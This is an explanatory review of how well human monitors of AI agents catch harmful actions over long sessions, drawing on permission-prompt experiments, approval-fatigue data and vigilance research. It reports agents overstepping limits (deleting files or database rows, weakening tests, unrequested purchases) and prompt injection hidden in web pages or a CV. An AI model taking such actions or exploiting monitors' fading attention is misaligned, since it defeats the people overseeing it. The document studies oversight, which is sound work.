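# Do brief instructions to human monitors of AI agents survive long sessions?

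## Monitors, briefings and what it means for an instruction to last

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, can be permanent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, list failures ranging from lost local files to databases erased by an agent from the coding company Replit. Companies that build or use agents therefore often make sure a person can stop the agent.

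The person monitoring an AI agent may first get a briefing, a short instruction that takes seconds to a few minutes. It typically names some red flags and asks the monitor to stop the agent if one appears. The monitoring session can then last for hours. A briefing that works in the first ten minutes may no longer affect what the monitor catches at the end of the session, or in another session weeks later.

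### How people oversee agents

Monitors mostly work in one of three ways. They approve actions one at a time, with the agent paused until they answer. They let the agent run, watch it and interrupt. Or they review the work afterwards. (People also set limits before the agent starts, for instance on which folders it may touch, but at that stage there is nothing yet to monitor.)

Approval is the most visible form of human monitoring in agent products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major platforms have independently converged on agents that pause before consequential actions and wait for a recorded human decision. It also reports that two agent makers, Perplexity and Anthropic, regard approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno,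 Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how carefully people read the prompts.

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely followed an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Yet 69.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. These findings are compatible, since a person can interrupt now and then without watching steadily. Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users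 with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving towards active monitoring. That reading is a little generous, because the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with catching harm. Users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

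The developers in the interviews discussed reviewing afterwards more than any other form of monitoring, and 52.3% of the surveyed practitioners do it. It suits faulty code, which a reviewer can still fix, but it comes too late to stop a password from leaking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans have sent each action for approval to a classifier, an automated checker, instead of a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

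In the example used throughout, a developer asks an agent to repair a payment service. A colleague gives the developer a half-minute briefing on what to look out for: deletions, secrets such as passwords ending up where outsiders can read them, and tests that the agent has weakened so that faulty code will pass. The developer then answers 200 permission prompts. That number is realistic, since Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, describes hundreds in a single session. If 1% of the actions are harmful, the developer has to catch two among the 200.

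### Official reliance on awareness

Real briefings are much like the colleague's. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for an agent that operates a web browser, tells users to stop the task immediately if the agent suddenly turns to unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Any of these could mean that someone has hidden malicious instructions in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. *Use Cowork safely*, which covers another Anthropic agent, is less specific and tells users to monitor the agent for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

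European law also relies on awareness. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to override the system and halt it. But the article sets no test of whether awareness lasts and no period over which it should. The requirement also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule would not cover the developer with the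 payment service unless the agent were part of a high-risk system.

### Four premises

Relying on a briefing makes sense if four things are true when a harmful action appears:

1. The monitor still remembers the briefing.
2. The monitor has it in mind at that moment.
3. The monitor recognises the action as a case of what the briefing described.
4. The monitor thinks objecting is worth the trouble.

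Each can fail while the others still work. Memory fails if the developer is asked at prompt 180 what to look out for and names deletions and secrets but cannot recall the tests.

Monitors can stop paying attention even when they remember their instructions. At prompt 140, the developer can still recite all three red flags but is thinking about the payment bug and presses "yes". One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Someone whose attention lapsed in this way would still pass a quiz on the instructions after the session.

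Recognition depends partly on what the approval prompt shows. A developer watching for deletions may see only a routine-looking request to run a setup script, when the script itself deletes files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a nearly identical case and reports that the approval prompt was uninformative in 31 of 290 problem reports, typically because it showed a command without its effects on files. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue more generally that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can observe enough of what it does and have enough control over it. A briefing adds to what monitors know but not to what they can observe or control, so repeating it won't help when the prompt hides the harm.

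Finally, the developer may remember the instruction, pay attention, recognise a deletion and approve it anyway. They may reason that thirty earlier deletions were harmless, that this is probably another old build folder, and that checking would take five minutes. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. If nearly all deletions are harmless, approving may be a reasonable bet rather than carelessness. The developer still remembers the instruction but now thinks a harmful deletion is less likely than they did at the briefing.

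The argument needs all four premises to hold at once, so small losses multiply. If each premise held 90% of the time when the ones before it held, the briefing would be effective for about 66% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Measuring what a monitor catches

The obvious measure is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor stops. It is not enough alone, because a monitor who stopped everything would score 100%. It needs the false alarm rate beside it:

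H (detection rate) = harmful actions stopped ÷ all harmful actions

F (false alarm rate) = harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions

Signal detection theory, which grew up around tasks such as reading radar screens, combines the two. It assumes that every action gives the monitor some impression of suspiciousness. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the theory in its simplest form treats them as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The response criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the monitor objects. The formulas are:

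d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of zero means the monitor cannot tell harmful from harmless actions. A higher c means the monitor has to be more suspicious before objecting.

Suppose a team of monitors sees 10 harmful and 990 harmless actions an hour. In hour one it detects 60% of the harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 10%, or 6 catches and 99 needless stops. In hour three the rates are 30% and 2%, or 3 catches and about 20 needless stops. Sensitivity is the same in hour one, 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, as in hour three, −0.52 − (−2.05) = 1.53, but the criterion has risen from 0.51 to 1.29. On this model, the monitors still tell harmful from harmless actions as well as they did in hour one, and detection has halved only because they are less willing to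 object.

The false alarm rate carries that conclusion, as other possible outcomes for hour three make plain:

| Hour three | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors object less readily | 30% | 2% | 1.53 |
| Monitors approve half the prompts unread | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| Monitors stop as many harmless actions as in hour one | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |

Someone who knew only that detection had fallen to 30% could not choose among these. The same gap limits some of the most relevant evidence. In its experiment with permission prompts, Anthropic reported how often testers caught a dangerous command but not how often they raised false alarms.

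A raised criterion can also be expressed as a lower weight on misses relative to needless stops. A monitor who wanted to minimize the total harm from both errors would object only when the evidence for harm outweighed both the rarity of harm (990 to 10, or 99 to 1) and the harm of a needless stop relative to a miss. Working backwards from the figures, the team acts as though a miss is about 45 times as bad as a needless stop in hour one, and about 14 times as bad in hour three. The monitors may have come to care less about misses. Or they may have begun the day expecting more harm than they met and adjusted their expectations, which would produce the same shift with no change in what they care about.

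With only ten harmful actions, a drop from six catches to three could be luck. Real experiments have to pool results from many monitors or many hours before figures like these are reliable.

### Has the briefing worn off?

Even a real loss of sensitivity would not show that a briefing had stopped working, because monitors who were never briefed also get tired and bored. Unbriefed monitors also catch some harmful actions by common sense, so the briefing's effect is the difference between the two groups. Testing whether that effect lasts requires measuring both groups early and late in the session. Monitors should be assigned to the groups at random, because otherwise the briefed group may contain more careful people.

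Suppose detection falls from 60% to 30% among briefed monitors. We can't tell from that drop alone whether the briefing still helps, because that depends on how unbriefed monitors do over the same period. If they stay at 30% throughout, the briefing no longer helps. If they fall from 30% to 15%, the briefed monitors still catch twice as many harmful actions as the unbriefed ones, as they did at the start.

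In the case where detection falls in both groups, whether the briefing has faded depends on the scale. Its advantage has halved in percentage points, from 30 to 15, but the ratio between the two groups' detection rates has not changed. We would expect a constant ratio if fatigue made everyone skip half the prompts and the briefing kept its full effect on the prompts people still read. For someone deciding whether to rely on the briefing, the percentage-point difference matters more. With ten harmful actions an hour, the briefing prevents three early on and one and a half later. An experimenter should say in advance which scale will be used to judge whether the briefing has faded, and should report false alarms in all four cells, since a briefing can raise detection merely by making people object to more of everything.

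Such a comparison needs many participants. If each participant sees only one harmful action, and so gives one yes-or-no result, an experimenter would need about 275 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the advantage had shrunk from 30 points to 15 at the 5% significance level. Showing each participant more harmful actions would reduce that number, but it would also make harm less rare than it is in real work, and rarity may be part of what makes monitors less attentive.

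## How well people oversee AI agents as a session goes on

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 participants, putting them all in one group and briefing none of them. It published the results in August 2026 to explain why a classifier would take over most approvals in Claude Code. The results are the most direct evidence so far on how well people approve an agent's actions over a session, and they suggest that people do it poorly.

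### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour.

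They refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the full breakdown follows from that:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

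The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Adding their refusals to the classifier's would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. The developer repairing the payment service reaches prompt 50 a quarter of the way through the session. If both harmful actions came after that, and the developer had a 5% chance of catching each, the developer would miss both about 90% of the time.

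### Reading the fall from 17% to 5%

The early and late figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind each figure or a margin of error. If every tester belonged to one group or the other, the overall rate of 13.6% would imply about 300 people in the late group, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. But there may have been a middle group with its own rate, in which case the late group could have been much smaller. If only 20 testers got past 50 prompts, for example, 5% would mean that one of them caught the command. Even if the true rate were still 17%, chance would produce a result that low about one time in eight.

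Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click than average, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Suppose no tester became less careful during a session, and half were careful people who caught 30% of dangerous commands while the other half were hasty people who caught 4%. Together they would catch 17%. For the rate to drop to 5% only because the mix of testers changed, 96% of the late group would have to be hasty. That is hard to believe, so at least some of the decline probably came from individuals becoming less careful.

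This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection that psychologists observe when people monitor something for a long time. But without false alarm rates we can't tell whether testers got worse at spotting danger or just less willing to object. To illustrate roughly, suppose they began by refusing 3% of harmless prompts, which is about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in real work. Sensitivity would then be 0.93 early in the session. It would have fallen to 0.24 if the false alarm rate stayed at 3%, but would not have changed if that rate dropped to 0.5%. If testers had instead stopped reading most prompts, refusals of dangerous and harmless prompts would have fallen in proportion, leaving false alarms at about 0.9%. The same sessions must have produced thousands of answers to ordinary prompts, which could help to separate these explanations, but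 Anthropic's post does not report them.

The test setup could have biased the results in either direction. The code was not the testers' own and they had nothing to lose if it broke, which would make most people less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. The independent developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval does not keep people safe, but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. Willison also wanted outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, made more modest claims. The classifier version it describes blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone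 beyond what the user wanted. The post calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Data from real work provide some support. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because it covers only flagged sessions, an AI model graded them, and the people who used the classifier may have differed from those who did not.

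The experiment measured unbriefed monitors early and late in a session, which are two of the four conditions in the comparison described earlier. A half-minute warning about deletions and leaked secrets might have raised the early detection rate of 17%, the late rate of 5%, both or neither. The early rate was low enough to leave room for a warning to help.

### Commands approved, plans rejected

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same Anthropic post. That number is weak evidence of approval fatigue by itself, though it is often cited as such. If 1% of actions were harmful, a perfect monitor would still approve 99% of actions. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It thinks people click reflexively partly because users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

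The contrast shows that Claude Code's users do not habitually agree to everything, but it is much weaker evidence that people would catch more harm by reviewing plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another library or forgot to mention a requirement. They usually have less reason to object to a command to run the tests. Plans also come up less often, and asking for a different one is much less disruptive than stopping work already under way.

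Plans may still be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an analysis of how agent products ask for permission, ranks plans and previews of file changes among the most informative displays, and the usual approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, as the least informative. But more information does not always help people judge more accurately. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A fair test of the format would randomly assign people to see the same harmful step in either a plan or a command prompt, and count false alarms as well as correct detections.

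People can do much better than 13.6% when approving actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. If the pooled figures are treated as a single monitor's, the false alarm rate is 5.9% and the sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8.

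Several things could explain the gap between the two experiments. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were overreach, the descriptions were in plain language, and supervising was the participants' whole job. They also spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions, so they had little time to get tired. The overreach was milder too, and some of it hardly bothered people. 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport when they hadn't asked for a call, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The result gives an idea of what fresh monitors can do when problems are common, but it doesn't show how well they would do by prompt 50.

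### Reviewing finished code

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly talked about reviewing work afterwards. An October 2026 experiment on that kind of oversight found that people got better at it as they went along. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct solution, one silent defect (wrong code that passed the automated checks) and one visible failure (wrong code that failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem). Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They submitted each solution once it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

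At the start, the researchers warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, because the checks tested only the basics. This warning is a relevant briefing in the sense used here, but every participant received it, so we can't tell how they would have done without it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. Only 8% fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, while 75% fixed a billing function that ignored refunds. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence was a poor guide to success, as participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

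The misses did not come from a simple failure to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory automated check. What mattered was what they did:

- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 cases people examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and 35 of these produced evidence that could expose the defect.
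- In 5 of those 35 cases the participant did not realise what the evidence meant, and in another 4 they saw the defect but failed to fix it.

In the billing task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example might not reveal a problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A participant could remember the warning about the checks, take it seriously and test for several minutes without trying that case. This is mostly a failure of recognition, the third of the four premises, and repeating the warning would not have told anyone what to test.

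Participants improved over the session, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 91% did in both rounds), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Smartwatch data suggested that their physiological arousal gradually fell, but this did not make them worse at the task.

Participants likely improved because the researchers showed them all their first-round results before the second round. One participant had felt sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect traps. Practice may also have helped, and we can't separate the two effects without a group that saw no results. The agent was also wrong in two tasks out of three, which would keep most people alert. Anthropic's testers got no reported feedback and saw only one planted command in a long run of prompts,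 so they had nothing similar to renew their suspicion.

A visible failure by itself did less to help participants catch silent defects. They caught 39% of them before seeing a visible failure in the round and 40% after. Timing may have mattered, since participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If so, the effect fades quickly, but the second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

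### Less care, or a different way of watching?

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study examines how people's habits differ over hundreds of sessions. Experienced users fully auto-approve more of their sessions but also interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change in how they oversee the agent. A more worrying interpretation is that they have become less careful.

Experienced users could interrupt agents more often because they auto-approve more sessions, so a higher interruption rate doesn't rule out carelessness. A person who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent already stops before each one. Suppose users always interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in fully auto-approved ones, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall interruption rate is then 5% if 20% of sessions are auto-approved, and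 9% if 40% are. The 1% and 21% are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's figures for new and experienced users through a shift to auto-approval alone, without anyone watching more closely.

Anthropic offers two further explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and new users may approve step by step mainly because that was the default setting at the time. Another possible explanation is that users who reach 750 sessions, who presumably like the product, trusted it more from the start. Because the study did not measure how often users missed a harmful action, it does not show whether the new method protects them better or worse than the old one.

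People's own accounts give more support to the pessimistic view. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. Before a small usability study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Of the 290 reports of file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking permission.

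People sometimes check less on purpose. Dissanayake and colleagues held 12 interviews before their experiment, and several people described checking less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or once the AI had done well for a while. One called it a problem of discipline, not of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist. These are different problems for a briefing to address. A reminder might help someone whose attention has drifted, but it would probably do less for someone who already knows what it says and has decided that checking is not worth the time.

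### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared what briefed and unbriefed overseers of AI agents catch, let alone done so both early and late in a session. Three studies come close.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's choice of job candidate. Some participants saw a single warning at the start, some saw a small reminder with every reply, and some saw an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, 8.6% of those who saw the opening warning said yes or were unsure, compared with 20% of those who saw constant reminders and 25% of those who saw alerts.

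Only 24% of the first group had noticed the warning, so for most of them it failed because they missed it, not because they forgot it. Every group got a warning, so we can't tell whether 8.6% is better than the rate with no warning. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes: 101, 103 and 99 in its description of the random assignment, but 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Only the second set fits the reported overall rate of 14.1%. The ranking of the three warnings needs some caution until someone explains the difference.

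One group in Yan's experiment gave themselves something like a briefing. Before the simulated day began, they set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the assistant to act, required it to ask first, or forbade the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and reviewed every action individually. Thinking about the risks in advance did not make them stricter, and may even have reassured them that the system was already following their wishes. But Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising, and actions under a "never" rule did not produce a prompt, so the count left out some of the actions people were most likely to refuse. The group also saw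 fewer prompts, so the comparison tested a whole permission system more than advance instruction.

The cleanest comparison concerns chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. Two groups first read a briefing that defined five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and favouring a brand, and one of these groups also had to write an example. The control group, which got no help, followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, and neither briefing reduced that significantly. Warnings that appeared during the conversation and needed no reply cut it to 53.7%. Participants could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

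These people were taking advice, which is a different task from deciding whether an agent may delete a folder. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the briefing. If the briefing did little, hours of monitoring can't be the reason, because the longer of the two conversations had only 15 turns.

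## Forgetting an instruction versus losing attention to it

A developer who is asked to recite the red flags only has to remember them, because the question brings them to mind. During the session, the developer has to think of the briefing unprompted, in the middle of other work, when a harmful command appears.

Psychologists have mostly studied this problem in two separate fields. Research on prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, looks at people who are busy with another task when the time to act comes. Research on vigilance looks at people whose main task is to watch. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* credits the psychologists Graf and Uttl with the distinction that people in a vigilance task may keep rehearsing what they have to do, whereas in prospective memory proper they have stopped thinking about it and must bring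 it back to mind. Someone hired to watch an agent's output is closer to the vigilance case, while the developer, who is thinking about a payment bug between prompts, is closer to the prospective memory case.

### Remembering to act

An intention has two parts, what to do and when to do it. According to *The benefits of mind wandering on a naturalistic prospective memory task*, once a person has formed an intention, it leaves working memory, the few things a person can hold in mind at once, and moves into storage. So it is normal for the developer not to be thinking of the briefing at prompt 140. This becomes a problem only if a deletion appears and doesn't remind the developer of the briefing.

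Most experiments on this follow a design by the psychologists Einstein and McDaniel, which *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* describes. Participants do an absorbing task, originally a short-term memory test, and are also told to do something extra if a particular cue appears.

How easily people remember an instruction depends a lot on the kind of cue. Suppose the main task is to decide whether strings of letters are real words. If the cue is a particular word, participants read it anyway, and recognising it can bring the instruction back with little effort. If the cue is a syllable, they can do the main task without noticing it, so they have to check for it separately. Psychologists call the first kind of cue focal and the second non-focal, and *Looking for cues over time* uses these examples to define them. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* explains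 that checking occupies working memory and slows the main task. Brain scans are consistent with this. In an experiment by McDaniel and colleagues, described in *The Future Orientation of Past Memory*, an area at the front of the brain stayed active throughout the task when people had to look out for syllables, but not when they had to look out for whole words.

*Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, a review, describes the experiment closest to a long session. Participants made more than 500 decisions about strings of letters, and the experimenters stressed how important that task was. The cue for the instructed response appeared only once, at the very end. People with a focal cue usually remembered to respond, while people with a non-focal cue very rarely did. Both groups had waited equally long, so the wait alone cannot have erased the instruction. More likely, people had stopped checking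 for the cue. Success with the non-focal cue depended on whether people happened to be checking around the time it appeared, and earlier studies had found that checking declines over a session, especially when no cue appears.

This is fairly good evidence that attention fails before memory does within a single session. It doesn't prove the same for the developer, who has three red flags to remember instead of one cue and could forget one of them. But it does suggest that the developer will notice some flags more reliably than others. Someone who reads each command to see whether it helps the repair will come across the word "delete" anyway, which makes it close to a focal cue, though no cue is focal for a developer who doesn't read the command. A weakened test is easier to miss, because the developer could read the edit, see that it concerns the right file and approve it without asking whether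 the new test is easier to pass than the old one. Answering that question takes a separate check, which at two extra seconds a prompt would add nearly seven minutes over 200 prompts.

A demanding main task can also stop an obvious cue from reminding someone of an instruction. In two experiments reported in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, Harrison and colleagues encouraged participants to let the cue remind them instead of checking for it. A moderately demanding extra task did not impair performance, but generating random numbers, which takes constant effort, did. Debugging probably varies between those levels of demand, so a deletion may not remind a developer of the briefing while they are tracing a difficult fault, even though an identical one would have done so ten minutes earlier.

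### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and reported when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, the same rate as harmful actions in the developer's session.

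Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with most of the decline occurring within 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it within the first 15. In demanding tasks, the decline can begin in under five minutes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual performance rarely follows the smooth curve seen in groups.

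Mackworth also tried two things that resemble repeating a briefing. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had lowered it overall. Others had a second display on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

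Reviewers describe these results somewhat differently. Shalev credits the "motivating message" for the improvement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, class the telephone call as an interruption and write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The encouragement and the interruption arrived together, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. The danger-zone result suggests that advance warnings may not help, since those participants knew exactly when to pay attention and still did no better. But they also had a second display to watch, which could have cancelled out some benefit.

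### Less able or less willing to object

In the early 1960s, researchers began to ask whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a loss of sensitivity) or only more reluctant to report a signal (a higher response criterion). Broadbent and Gregory found only greater reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock, found a loss of sensitivity. By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had concluded from dozens of studies that the criterion rose consistently, while a loss of sensitivity was uncommon and was about 20% when it occurred. Parasuraman then found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

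A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, contradicted this consensus. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity declined in the great majority, including in slow tasks.

Some of those declines may be artefacts, because people on a watch raise very few false alarms and a rate near zero has little room to fall. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of harmful actions early on and 60% later, and objects to none of the 100 harmless actions in each period. d′ can't be calculated from a rate of exactly zero, so an experimenter might count each zero as half a false alarm. Measured sensitivity then drops from 3.6 to 2.8. But the monitor's true false alarm rate could have fallen from 0.6% to 0.06%, which 100 harmless actions are too few to reveal. In that case, sensitivity would have stayed at 3.5 and only the criterion would have changed.

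Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking participants to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words all named ordinary objects. For another, some named creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for a target and so produce more false alarms. In a comparison of only the targets and these near misses, people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers objected strongly, and Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss all losses of sensitivity on this evidence.

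A newer method also detects lapses, moments when a person isn't processing the display at all. The experimenter varies how obvious the signals are, because someone with a stricter criterion will miss more of the faint ones, while someone who has lapsed will miss obvious ones too. The first such study found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. The loss of sensitivity mostly disappeared in later data. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues whose title reports changes in bias and lapses "but not sensitivity".

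On balance, then, the evidence is mildly encouraging for briefings. A reminder cannot improve someone's eyesight, but it might restore the attention of a person who has lapsed or make a reluctant one readier to object. How long the effect would last depends on why the criterion rose. Craig reanalysed 30 studies and found that people tend to begin by expecting too many signals, then adjust until they respond about as often as signals occur. If a briefing made harm sound common, the monitor would make the same adjustment after seeing enough harmless commands.

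### Why attention fades

The explanations for the vigilance decrement differ a good deal in how much hope they leave for repeating a briefing:

| Explanation | What changes during a session | What repeating the briefing should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted resources | The capacity to attend runs low | Little, unless the monitor also rests |
| Underload and mind wandering | Attention drifts because the task is dull | Help for a while, though any interruption might do as much |
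| Falling value of effort | Watching seems less worthwhile than doing or thinking about something else | Help if it changes what the monitor expects to gain or lose |
| Fading goal | The purpose of the task loses its hold because it has been active for too long | Help if the monitor has put the task aside and takes it up again |

The main evidence for the exhausted-resources explanation is the effect of task difficulty. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and lack of sleep made them steeper still. But they also cite experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, which fits the underload explanation better.

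Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, measured drifting attention directly. They asked 310 students to press a key for every digit except 3, which came up about 5% of the time, and occasionally interrupted them to ask whether their minds were on the task. Over ten minutes, a measure of accuracy fell by 6.9%, while ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of about −0.48 between the two trends), though this doesn't establish which caused the other.

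Participants who said they were motivated had a smaller rise in mind wandering and steadier response times, as we would expect if effort depends on its value. Motivation had no detectable effect on the fall in accuracy. Lupiáñez and colleagues take the study as evidence that motivation softens the decline in performance, but it supports this only for response times.

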